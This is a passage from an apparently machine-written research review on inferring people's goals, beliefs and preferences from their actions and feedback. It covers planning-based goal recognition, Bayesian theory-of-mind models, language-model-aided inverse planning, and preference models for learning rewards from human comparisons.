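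Ramírez and Geffner compare the complying plan with a non-complying one, and not with the best plan overall, because this can separate goals whose best plans all include the observed actions. In their example, someone walking on a grid takes a first step north. One possible destination is due north, another is to the north-west and a third is to the north-east. The step lies on a shortest route to all three, so the strict version can't separate them. But someone heading due north would have to walk two extra squares to avoid that step, while someone heading for either of the others could start by going sideways without walking any further. With $\beta$ at 1 and equal priors, the destination due north gets a probability of 47% and the others 27% each.

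The method considers only the best plan that fits the observations and the best plan that doesn't, which can distort the likelihoods. If four routes to a goal are equally good and only one fits the observations, the likelihood should be about a quarter. The formula gives a half because the best plan that fits is exactly as good as the best plan that doesn't.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six settings. In one, the observer had to work out which of 20 words a person was spelling with blocks. With an optimal planner and only 10% of the actions visible, the true word was always among the most probable, but on average six words tied for first place. With all the actions visible, the average fell to 1.13. The optimal planner took 20 to 35 minutes per problem. Recognition also depends on how accurately the planner estimates the cost of each plan. A faster planner that stopped at the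 first plan it found took under a minute, but it ranked the true word first in only 73% of problems, even with every action visible.

For journeys, a program can rank the possible destinations with much less computation. Masters and Sardina imagine an airport surveillance system that has to work out which gate a passenger is heading for while the passenger crosses and recrosses the terminal to get a newspaper and a coffee. The distance already walked is the same whichever gate they want, so it can't affect the ranking. The system only has to take each gate's distance from the passenger's current position and subtract its distance from the entrance. If gate A is 400 metres from the entrance and 100 metres from the passenger, it scores −300. If gate B is 300 metres from the entrance and 250 metres from the passenger, it scores −50. Gate A has the lower score, so it is the more probable destination.

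The calculation finds a destination but discards most of the plan. The details about the newspaper and the coffee cancel out, though they would interest an observer trying to learn the passenger's tastes.

### Counting landmarks

Solving two planning problems for every goal takes a lot of time. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) avoid most of this work by looking for landmarks. A landmark is a fact that must become true, or an action that must happen, at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, a box that has to travel by air must at some point be inside a plane.

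The program finds landmarks by working backwards from the goal. If every action that could produce a necessary fact also requires some other fact, that other fact is probably a landmark too. To check, the program removes all the actions that produce it and tests whether the goal is now unreachable. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning itself, so the program runs these tests in a simplified world where no action undoes anything, and it may miss some landmarks. It needs to find the landmarks only once for each goal.

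After that, recognition is a matter of counting:

$$\text{score}(G) = \frac{\text{landmarks of } G \text{ reached so far}}{\text{all landmarks found for } G}$$

A program can often fill in actions that the observer missed. If a person must pass through A, B and C in that order and the observer sees them at C, the program counts A and B as well.

Pereira and colleagues give another example with lettered blocks, where the candidate words are RED, BED and SAD. The observer sees the person take E off A and put it on D. The person has then reached 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED (60%), 5 of 10 for BED (50%) and 5 of 11 for SAD (45%), so the program picks RED. If the designer allows a margin of 10 percentage points, the program returns both RED and BED.

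The person's two moves serve RED and BED equally, because both words need E on top of D. RED scores higher because R is already free on the table, while B is buried under D. The cost-difference method would give RED and BED the same likelihood, because spelling either word from this starting position requires both moves. A landmark score measures how far along each goal is, including any progress already in place at the start. Pereira and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to landmarks shared by fewer of the candidate goals, but neither version produces a probability.

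### Plans that rest on false beliefs

The methods described so far assume that the person understands the situation as well as the observer does. Kautz limits his theory to correct plans, and Ramírez and Geffner assume that both parties know the starting situation completely. Neither method could recognise the plan of Pollack's hospital caller.

Pollack built a small program called SPIRIT that deals with such plans in questions about computer mail. In one example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to make the file readable by faculty members only. Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to system managers. A planner with the observer's knowledge would treat the change of permissions as a wasted step. SPIRIT looks for something the user might believe that would make the step sensible, and it has two main ways to find it:

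- It can assume that the user understands the rule but has a fact wrong. Here the user would know that system managers are exempt but not that Tom is one.
- It can assume that the user has the rule slightly wrong. Here the user would know Tom's job but not that system managers are exempt.

The two explanations require different replies. The first user needs to know that Tom is the system manager, while the second needs to know that permissions don't stop system managers.

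An observer needs a limit on which false beliefs it can attribute to a person, because strange enough beliefs can make any action a step towards any goal. Pollack imagines someone who wants to talk to Kathy and therefore asks how to stand on their head. An observer could invent a belief that would explain this, but SPIRIT attributes only beliefs that are close to its own or are common misconceptions. If no such belief fits, the observer should conclude that the request is incoherent, and a sensible reply is "Huh?" SPIRIT handled only a few examples, and each new subject would need its own list of typical mistakes.

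### Language models as recognisers

Language models contain a good deal of information about how people do things, so they might be able to recognise goals without a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested this in four standard planning domains: stacking blocks, a student's movements around a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots that move containers at a dock. "Zero-shot" means that the models got no worked examples or extra training.

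Each prompt gave the rules of the domain, the starting situation, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions in order. The model had to give every goal a score, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for the highest score and explain its reasoning. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was on that list. The researchers varied the share of actions that the model saw from 10% to 100%, with 429 problems at each partial level and 163 with every action visible. They compared four models with the landmark method:

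| Method | Accuracy, 10% visible | Goals returned, 10% visible | Accuracy, all visible | Goals returned, all visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8% | 1.3 | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 67.3% | 4.9 | 96.9% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 44.8% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 3.0% | 0.1 | 24.5% | 0.3 |

This measure favours observers that return more goals, and one that returned every candidate would score 100%. With few actions visible, GPT-OSS scored much higher than the landmark method, but it also returned nearly four times as many goals. In the blocks domain, which had about 20 candidates per problem, GPT-OSS returned 6.6 goals on average and was correct 63% of the time, compared with about 33% for a random list of that length. The landmark method returned 1.3 goals on average and was correct 44% of the time, compared with about 6% by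 chance.

Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision, which divides the credit for a correct answer by the number of goals returned. This is the chance that an assistant would be right if it picked one goal at random from the list. With 10% of the actions visible, precision was 39% for the landmark method, 28% for GPT-OSS, 16% for GPT-4o and 15% for GPT-5.4.

A long list of goals isn't necessarily a mistake, however, because many goals may be tied after one or two moves. In one such case, Ramírez and Geffner's optimal planner returned six words out of 20 and always included the true one. The landmark method almost always returns a single goal, and with so little evidence that goal is wrong more often than right. For learning preferences, it would be better to keep all the plausible goals with calibrated probabilities, and to score those probabilities directly.

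When every action is visible, the lists are short, so the accuracy figures are easier to compare. GPT-OSS nearly matched the landmark method, while GPT-4o did no better than it had with a tenth of the evidence. GPT-5.4 got 96% of the truck deliveries right but only 54% of the dock problems, whose plans were about 52 actions long. Qwen often returned nothing.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how well they combine evidence as it accumulates, since all of them have knowledge of the domains. Their results may also differ because they did different amounts of reasoning before answering. GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o, which is little more than the answer itself. The prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason beforehand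 had to give its scores before writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.4 might do much better if it reasoned for longer before answering, which would be easy to test.

The prompt also didn't mention that some actions might be missing. When the visible actions seemed impossible to perform in sequence, GPT-OSS sometimes gave every goal the same score, and Qwen sometimes refused to answer. These responses make the results with few actions harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model at the time of the experiments, but stronger models have come out since. The scores are therefore best read as a record of early 2026.

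### Candidate goals and known costs

All these methods must be given the person's possible goals in advance. Kautz's program has a library, the planners and the landmark method have a list of candidate goals, and the language models received the same kind of list in their prompts. The standard definition of the problem assumes that the true goal is on the list. Outside a benchmark it may not be, and the probabilities don't show when it is missing. In the worked example, A got 98%. If the designer had left out a third goal that explained the actions just as well as A, A would still have got 98%, but the correct figure would have been 49%.

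The cost-based methods also assume the observer knows what each action costs the person. Masters and Sardina note that $\beta$ reflects how far the person is sensitive to the same costs as the observer. A low $\beta$ lowers the program's confidence in general, but it can't identify which costs are wrong.

Suppose the observed action in the worked example was a walk along the river, and the person enjoys this walk enough to take 5 off the cost of any plan that includes it. Goal A then has a cost of 1 with the walk and 8 without it, while goal B has a cost of 5 with it and 6 without it. The posterior for A falls from 98% to 58%. To calculate this correctly, the program would already need to know that the person enjoys the walk.

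## How do people infer plans, and can machines do the same?

From infancy, people work out what others are trying to do without being given a list of goals or told how much effort each action takes. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which infants aged six to twelve months watched shapes move around obstacles. The infants expected a shape to keep heading for the same goal by the most efficient route, even when the obstacles changed.

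One explanation is that people have a rough model of how others plan and run it backwards. Bayesian theory of mind turns this explanation into a computation, which researchers can compare with people's judgments and engineers can build into an observer. ("Theory of mind" is the psychologists' name for the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to others.)

### The computation

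The observer needs a model of planning, which gives the probability of each action for someone with a given goal and given beliefs. It also needs a prior over goals and beliefs. After each action it applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(g, b_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \;\propto\; P(a_t \mid g, b_t)\; P(b_t \mid b_{t-1}, s_t)\; P(g, b_{1:t-1} \mid a_{1:t-1}, s_{1:t-1})$$

Here $g$ is the goal, and $a_t$, $b_t$ and $s_t$ are the person's action, their beliefs and the state of their surroundings at step $t$. The first factor is how likely the action is for someone with that goal and those beliefs. The second is how likely the person is to hold those beliefs, given what they can see. The third is the observer's conclusion from the step before. This method scores every action as it happens, while recognition by cost difference compares two whole plans for each goal.

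If the person can see everything, their beliefs always match their surroundings, so the observer doesn't need to infer those beliefs. Baker and colleagues studied this simpler case in 2009. They modeled planning by applying the Boltzmann-rational rule to movement on a grid, with a penalty of 1 for a straight step and $\sqrt{2}$ for a diagonal step.

### Three experiments with mazes

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of "aliens" moving around a grid towards the letter A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some animations it had a gap. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each letter was to be the goal. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on the path. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach a marked goal from several starting points, then predicted which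 of two routes it would take from a new one.

The researchers compared these ratings with four models. The first assumes one fixed goal, so it treats every detour as noise. The second lets the goal change, and the third lets the alien visit a subgoal first. The fourth is a simple rule that uses only the latest move. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with the average human rating.

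| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most of the paths were easy to read. It failed when the latest moves were ambiguous. For example, when an alien walked round a wall that had a gap in it, people thought it was less likely to be heading for B, because it would then have gone through the gap. Several steps later, when the latest moves fitted A and B equally well, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule ignored the earlier moves past the gap and rated A and B about the same.

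The third experiment is the most relevant to plans, since a subgoal is part of a plan. An observer could explain any path perfectly by inventing enough subgoals, so it has to weigh the better fit against the lower prior probability of an explanation with more subgoals. Suppose a commuter sometimes walks home past a certain corner, and the observer initially assigns a 2% probability to the commuter having a regular errand there. The commuter would pass the corner on 90% of trips with an errand and on 10% without one. One trip past the corner raises the probability of an errand to 16%, a second to 62% and a third to 94%.

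People's judgments followed this logic. They inferred a subgoal more strongly when the detour was longer and when the alien passed through the same midpoint from different starting points. But identifying a subgoal doesn't establish a preference, because the commuter, like the person walking past the river, may be running an errand or doing something they enjoy.

No single model of goals matched people's judgments best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen in a given setting. To check this, they calculated how probable the whole set of animations was under each model. In each experiment, the model that best explained the aliens' movements also best matched people's judgments.

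### Beliefs and desires together

In 2017 Baker, Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum studied judgments about someone who can't see everything. In their task, as described by Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, a student walks across a campus to choose a food truck for lunch. The trucks move around, and the student can see only some of them. Participants watch the student's path and judge what the student believed about the trucks and which food the student wanted.

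*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a similar task with restaurants, which shows why the two judgments depend on each other. Someone starts in a room where they can see only a Chinese restaurant, which is open. They walk past it until they can see a Japanese restaurant, then turn back and eat Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, they probably wanted Japanese food and settled for Chinese, but if it was open, the same path makes little sense.

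Suppose the person prefers either Japanese or Chinese food, with equal priors. At each stage they do what suits their preference and beliefs with probability 0.95, and otherwise do the opposite. Restaurants are usually open, so they expect the Japanese one to be open. Walking past the Chinese restaurant then has a probability of 0.95 if they prefer Japanese food and 0.05 if they prefer Chinese, so the observer is 95% sure they prefer Japanese. If the Japanese restaurant turns out to be closed, turning back is equally likely under either preference, so the observer stays 95% sure. If it is open, turning back has a probability of 0.05 if they prefer Japanese food and 0.95 if they prefer Chinese, so the observer's confidence falls to 50%.

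In the first case, an observer that ignored beliefs would wrongly assume that the person already knew the Japanese restaurant was closed. With that knowledge, both kinds of person would have eaten Chinese food straight away, so the observer would take the walk for a random mistake and learn nothing from it about what the person wanted.

### Inferring tastes from choices

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people infer preferences in the same way. Its model assumes that a person adds up the value of the items in each option and then chooses by the Boltzmann-rational rule. The observer inverts this rule to estimate how much the person values each item.

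In one worked example, each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing, with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The person takes a bag containing only sweet X and leaves two others, one containing A and the other B. This choice raises the probability that X is worth 2 to them from 0.40 to 0.56. If every bag had contained X, the probability would have stayed at 0.40, because the choice would have given no evidence about X's value.

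Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for X. For half of the students the items were sweets, and for the other half they were electric shocks, where the question was which shock the person could best tolerate. The model's ranking correlated with the average human ranking at 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. The researchers didn't fit the model to these rankings.

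They also tried a version that considered only how probable the choice would be if X were the person's favourite. Its correlation for sweets was −0.51. It gave high ranks to cases where only one bag was available, because someone who loves X would certainly take that bag, even though everyone else would too. People evidently also consider how likely the choice was overall, as Bayes' rule does by dividing by that probability.

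In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson noted that a choice is more revealing when the person takes fewer things and when they give up more, but he had no way to weigh these principles against each other. The model also provides a way to do this. Suppose that Rachel takes X and leaves C and E, while Lee takes X with A and leaves two pairs, B with C and D with E. The principles conflict here because Rachel took less but Lee gave up more. The model predicts that Rachel likes X more than Lee does, and the participants in a second experiment agreed.

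The results for individuals are more mixed. In the shock condition, a rule that used only one feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks, fitted 21 of 39 people better than the model did. So some people probably use shortcuts, at least with unfamiliar questions.

The task also didn't involve plans, and Jern and colleagues' model assigns all value to the items themselves. If someone took sweet X because a visiting nephew likes it, the model would still infer that they like X themselves. The experiment is good evidence that people can infer preferences by inverting a model of choice, but it doesn't show whether they separate tastes from plans when doing so.

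### Observers that expect imperfect planning

The maze models assume that a person knows the best route to every goal and makes mistakes only when following it. But people often make mistakes earlier, while planning, because they don't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model observer that allows for these planning mistakes.

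Their model of the person works as follows:

1. The person draws a random search budget, which limits how many possible situations they consider before acting.
2. They search for a way to the goal within this budget. At each point they tend to explore the situation with the lowest estimated total cost $f$ (the cost so far plus a rough guess at the rest), choosing it with a probability proportional to $\exp(-f/\gamma)$. A higher $\gamma$ makes the search more random.
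3. They follow the resulting partial plan to a promising situation.
4. When the plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, they draw a new budget and plan again.

The observer runs an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a collection of "particles", each of which is a guess at the person's goal together with a partial plan for reaching it:

1. It starts with several particles for each goal, all with equal weight and no plan.
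2. At each new step, it extends a particle's plan only if that plan doesn't already cover the current situation. This saves a great deal of computation, because the observer never has to solve the whole problem for every goal.
3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of what it has just observed, given that particle's plan.
4. If a few particles come to hold most of the weight, it can replace the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones. It can then vary the copies, for instance by replanning from the point where a guessed plan departed from the person's actual path.
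5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by its particles.

This lets the observer understand plans that fail. In one test, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem. It uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without noticing that it needs two more keys from elsewhere. It can then no longer reach the gem. Some particles combine the blue gem with a short plan that ends at the first door, and these predict exactly what the agent did. An observer that expected competent planning would instead conclude that the agent wanted something else. The cost-difference method can't handle such cases, because it assumes that the goal is always achievable.

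In a similar test of abandoned plans, an agent heads one way and then goes back for a key it had overlooked. Under Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the Boltzmann rule, undoing a step is a fairly likely slip, so the turn provides little evidence about the agent's goal. That method kept giving a high probability to the wrong gem after the agent had turned back, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer switched to the right one, as people did. Across ten paths rated by eight people, their observer's probabilities correlated with the human ratings at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the older method.

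The researchers also measured how often each method ranked the true goal first, three-quarters of the way along the path (see table). The last column shows results for a version of the older method that had an unfair advantage, because it could concentrate its computation on the situations that would actually come up.

| Setting | Candidate goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | The same, with advance knowledge |
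|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The scores of 33% and 5% are what guessing would give. In those settings the older method hadn't finished its calculations after 250,000 iterations, so the gap shows that it is impractical there, not that its assumptions are wrong. When given advance knowledge, the older method did slightly better than the new one at this late stage. The new method's clearest advantage is speed. With doors, keys and gems, it needed an average of 0.9 seconds per step, compared with 154 for the older method.

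The observer also benefits because many of the test paths came from the same model of planning that it assumes. On paths made by five real people, the observer ranked the true goal first 79% of the time with gems and 73% with blocks, which is encouraging because no one had fitted the model to those people. It still needs a list of goals, and it treats each goal as final, so it can infer that someone wants the blue gem but not what they want it for.

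### Adding language models

All of these observers need a researcher to write down the possible goals, the rules of the setting and the costs. Since 2025, several systems have used language models to supply some of this information, but still weigh the evidence with Bayes' rule or a training method derived from it.

In Gelpí and colleagues' system, the language model proposes hypotheses about what a person likes and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. The system then calculates the posterior with ordinary arithmetic. In the restaurant task with the Japanese restaurant closed, the system assigned a probability of 48% to the correct ranking of the three cuisines. The same model, GPT-4o, assigned it 1% when asked for the probabilities directly and 12% when asked to reason step by step.

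Another of their tests is close to the central problem of learning preferences from behaviour. A simulated office worker likes Thai and Indian food, but eats something else at three of four meals because of illness or a lack of choice. The system gave a 37% probability to the hypotheses naming the worker's real tastes, while the language model alone gave them 5% and gave 62% to a liking for plain or comforting food. The system did better because it estimated what the worker would have eaten in those circumstances under each hypothesis, and a meal that everyone would have eaten is not evidence of taste.

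In Ying and colleagues' system, the language model reads a description of a situation and writes a small program containing the rules, the person's possible goals and what the person can see. It also turns pictures of the scene into symbols. A descendant of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then does the inference. The table shows correlations with human judgments. The second column is for a version in which the language model wrote the same program but then answered the questions itself.

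| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Writes program and answers | Full system | OpenAI o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Keys that work once | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Keys that work repeatedly | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Keys that open doors of another colour | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

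On the food truck task, writing the program helped little until the Bayesian part did the inference, so the language model struggled with more than understanding the scene. But o3, a stronger model that reasons before answering, did about as well as the full system on two of the three key tasks. Models have improved a lot since, and the Bayesian part may now add less than it did in early 2025.

A third approach improves the estimates of how likely each action is. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, use a language model with up to 405 billion parameters to score a person's actions under each hypothesis about their goal and beliefs. The Bayesian part adds up these scores over time and picks the hypothesis with the highest total. Training so large a model is expensive, so they train a small one on simulated household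 activity and use it to correct the large one:

$$\bar{\pi}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(a) \times \frac{\pi_{\text{small, trained}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{small, untrained}}(a)}$$

If training made the small model four times as likely to take an action, the large model's probability for that action is multiplied by four, and then all the large model's probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

They tested this on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about people looking for things in a simulated flat, where the true goals and beliefs are known. The system answered 81.3% correctly, and the best earlier method 76.7%. Without the correction, the large model scored 69.4% in the same Bayesian procedure. There is no figure for this model answering alone. With text only, the system scored 77.8% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5%. On the goal questions, Gelpí and colleagues' method raised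 GPT-4's score from 34.0% to 67.5%.

AutoToM, also from 2025, automates the choice of model as well as the inference. It was designed for text, and when Ying and colleagues tried it on their visual tasks, it failed because the language models that described the scenes made too many mistakes. *MindZero* reports that methods of this kind are more accurate than language models alone, but too slow to help someone in real time.

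MindZero itself moves the Bayesian part into training. The language model sees some of a person's actions and writes several hypotheses $m_i$ about their goal, each with a probability $q_i$. It then receives the reward

$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(\text{actions} \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

A planner or another language model estimates the likelihoods. For any set of hypotheses, this reward is highest when the probabilities $q_i$ are those that Bayes' rule would give. In the Lisbon example, the products of prior and likelihood were 0.090, 0.018 and 0.044. An answer that put all the probability on the sister would score $\ln 0.090$, or −2.41, while the correct split of 59%, 12% and 29% would score $\ln 0.152$, or −1.88. After training, the model gives its hypotheses directly, and nobody has to tell it what people were really thinking.

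A simulated person finished household tasks faster with a helper that used these inferences. The speedup was 19.1% with a trained model of 4 billion parameters and 2.3% with the same model untrained. With Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, the speedup was 17.7% without extended reasoning. When the small model was trained to give just one hypothesis at a time, its speedup fell to 10.3%, because the helper committed to a hypothesis too early. Without the prior, the model could earn a high reward by guessing that the person wanted every object in the flat, since almost any action fits that goal.

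The gain also held with real people. Twelve participants finished their tasks 19.7% faster with the trained model's help, 2.6% faster with the untrained model's, and 23.4% faster with Gemini 3 Flash's. The difference between the trained model and Gemini 3 Flash was not significant.

### Does matching people mean being right?

Many of these results are correlations with human judgments. Ying and colleagues defend this measure because questions about the probability of someone's mental state have no correct answer. That is reasonable for an invented figure on a screen. But a real user has a real goal, and a machine can make the same mistakes about it that another person would.

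In the MMToM-QA results reported by Zhang and colleagues, people identified the goal correctly 88.5% of the time when they had both the video and a written description, 74.0% with only the description, and 64.6% with only the video. An observer that copied these people perfectly would be wrong about the goal in about a quarter of the text-only cases. An observer scored on its agreement with people could also be marked down for correct answers. On one group of text-only goal questions, people scored 65.0% and Gelpí and colleagues' system scored 80.4%, so matching people more closely would have made the system less accurate.

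In the maze experiments, some of the aliens that walked round the gap were on paths that the researchers had drawn to B. People judged B unlikely until the alien turned towards it, and the best-fitting model also gave B a low probability until then. These judgments were sensible, given the evidence and the assumption that aliens take efficient routes, but they favoured the wrong letter for most of the path. The match still counts as a success for the model, because the correlation measures how well it agrees with people, even when both are wrong.

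Correlation also doesn't measure how confident an observer is. If people's probabilities range from 10% to 90% and an observer's range from 40% to 60%, the two can still correlate perfectly. An assistant that has to decide whether to act on a guess needs the probabilities themselves to be right.

If people interpret each other by assuming roughly rational planning, a machine that matches them has probably learned the same assumption and will fail wherever that assumption is wrong. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that it is wrong in some areas. People may be close to ideal at finding their way around, so a rational model would suit mazes well. In other areas, people's model of other minds may be simpler than the minds it describes, much as their intuitive physics is simpler than real physics.

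Human-like inference is useful in its own right when someone is trying to make their intentions clear. A person who words a request for an assistant expects it to be understood as another person would understand it, so an assistant that interprets it that way will usually get the meaning right. When an observer is only watching, its accuracy has to be measured against what the person was actually trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' test on paths made by real people and MindZero's household study both measure accuracy this way. In the household study, however, the researchers set the participants' tasks, so the helper could succeed without learning anything about the participants' own preferences.

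## How does a plan shape the feedback people give?

Besides acting in front of an observer, people rate its answers, choose between two of its attempts, correct it, switch it off and give it instructions. A plan or an expectation can shape any of this feedback, just as it can shape an action. For example, someone may praise a poor attempt because it is better than the last one, or switch off a robot vacuum cleaner because the phone is ringing.

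### Feedback as a choice from a set

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* applies one formula to all these kinds of feedback. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$. A "grounding function" $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour $\xi$, because a reward function can score behaviour but not a button press or a sentence. The person then follows the Boltzmann-rational rule:

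$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

With an off switch, for example, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it counts as choosing the robot's behaviour so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing counts as choosing the whole course the robot was about to take. If $\beta$ is 1 and standing still is worth 0, the person presses the switch with probability 0.95 when carrying on is worth −3 to them, and with probability 0.05 when it is worth 3. A press therefore multiplies the odds that carrying on is worth −3 rather than 3 by about 20.

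| Feedback | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on the screen | The chosen clip |
| Demonstration | Every course the robot could take | The course they showed |
| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping here or carrying on |
| Praise or criticism | Praising or criticising | What the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |
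| Instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |

The observer usually has to guess the set of options, and according to the paper, a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong reward. Plans make wrong guesses more likely. The owner who silences the vacuum cleaner to take a call is choosing between a quiet room and a noisy one for the next ten minutes. An observer that thinks the choice was about the cleaning route will wrongly conclude that the owner doesn't want the hall cleaned.

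The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Milli (2022) points out in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that someone who sees a disaster coming will probably hit the off switch, while someone who sees a smaller mistake may try to correct it. If the person hits the off switch, an observer that knows both options were available can infer that the robot should have stopped and that the person probably saw a disaster coming.

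### Comparing two clips

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program learns a reward function from people's judgments and then trains a system to earn a high reward. People often judge by comparing two short clips of behaviour. The program is usually designed, like the one in Marklund and colleagues' proof, on the assumption that their choice depends only on the total reward inside each clip, called its partial return.

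Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best plan. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the reward inside clip $\sigma$ and $V^*(s)$ is the reward that the best plan would collect from state $s$ onwards. Marklund and Van Roy's score also adds the value of the final state, but it uses whatever future the person expects, not the best one.

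The two readings can lead to opposite preferences. In a simplified version of Knox and colleagues' driving game, a delivery van loses 1 for every move and gains 50 on reaching its destination, which is four moves away. A coin worth 1, which the van can collect once, lies one move in the wrong direction. The best plan ignores the coin and earns $50-4$, or 46. In clip A, the van makes two moves away from the destination and picks up the coin. In clip B, it makes two moves towards the destination.

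| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | −1 | −2 |
| Reward still to come on the best route | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 43 | 46 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

With $\beta$ at 1, a person who judges by partial return chooses clip A 73% of the time, while one who judges by regret chooses clip B 95% of the time. If the program uses a partial-return model for a person who judges by regret, it will estimate that the moves in clip B contain 3 more reward than those in clip A, when they actually contain 1 less.

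*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The program has learned how far each move falls short of the best available one. A van that always chooses the move with the smallest shortfall will still take the best route, so the mistake can go unnoticed. But the shortfalls depend on the map. If the road ahead closes, the program still gives high scores to moves towards it, even though the van can no longer get through.

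Knox and colleagues tested the two readings on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people, who first learned the driving game and its payoffs. Regret predicted their choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The advantage was small, and both models left most of the variation in choices unexplained.

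With small batches of comparisons, the program that assumed regret learned to drive almost perfectly more often than the partial-return program, but with large batches both always did. However, Knox and colleagues had collected a second round of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return program, which did worse than driving at random without them.

Partial return also has a flaw that more data can't fix. If every clip has the same length, adding a fixed amount to the reward for every move doesn't change any comparison. The program then can't distinguish a van that loses 1 per move from one that gains 1 per move, and the second van would earn the most reward by never arriving.

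Regret also relies on a demanding assumption, that people recognise the best plan. They may also be thinking about what this particular system will do next, rather than what a perfect one would do. Suppose the road in clip B runs past a sheep, and hitting it gives a reward of −50 and ends the trip. A van that hits the sheep half the time has an expected return of about −1 from there, rather than 48. Someone who expects clumsy driving could sensibly prefer clip A, even though the best plan hasn't changed.

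*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) confirmed in a human study that raters' beliefs about a system's abilities significantly affect their preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. In simulations, it was often better for raters not to assume that the system would act perfectly. *SP3O* (2026) uses a preference model that lies between partial return and regret. Its raters need to understand only what follows from the behaviour of the system they are judging, and they can learn some of that from the clips.

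A designer can also try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this. Showing people the calculated partial return or regret of each clip worked well, but it requires knowing the reward function. Training people to judge by one of these measures also worked, but for one of the two, the training failed when people had to apply it to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not in others. The same person, with the same preferences, can therefore give different answers depending on which question they think they are answering.

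Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most language model training has used single responses, for which the different interpretations of feedback largely agree. The distinction matters more for agents that take many steps, because a rater who sees only ten steps has to imagine the rest.

### Praise and criticism

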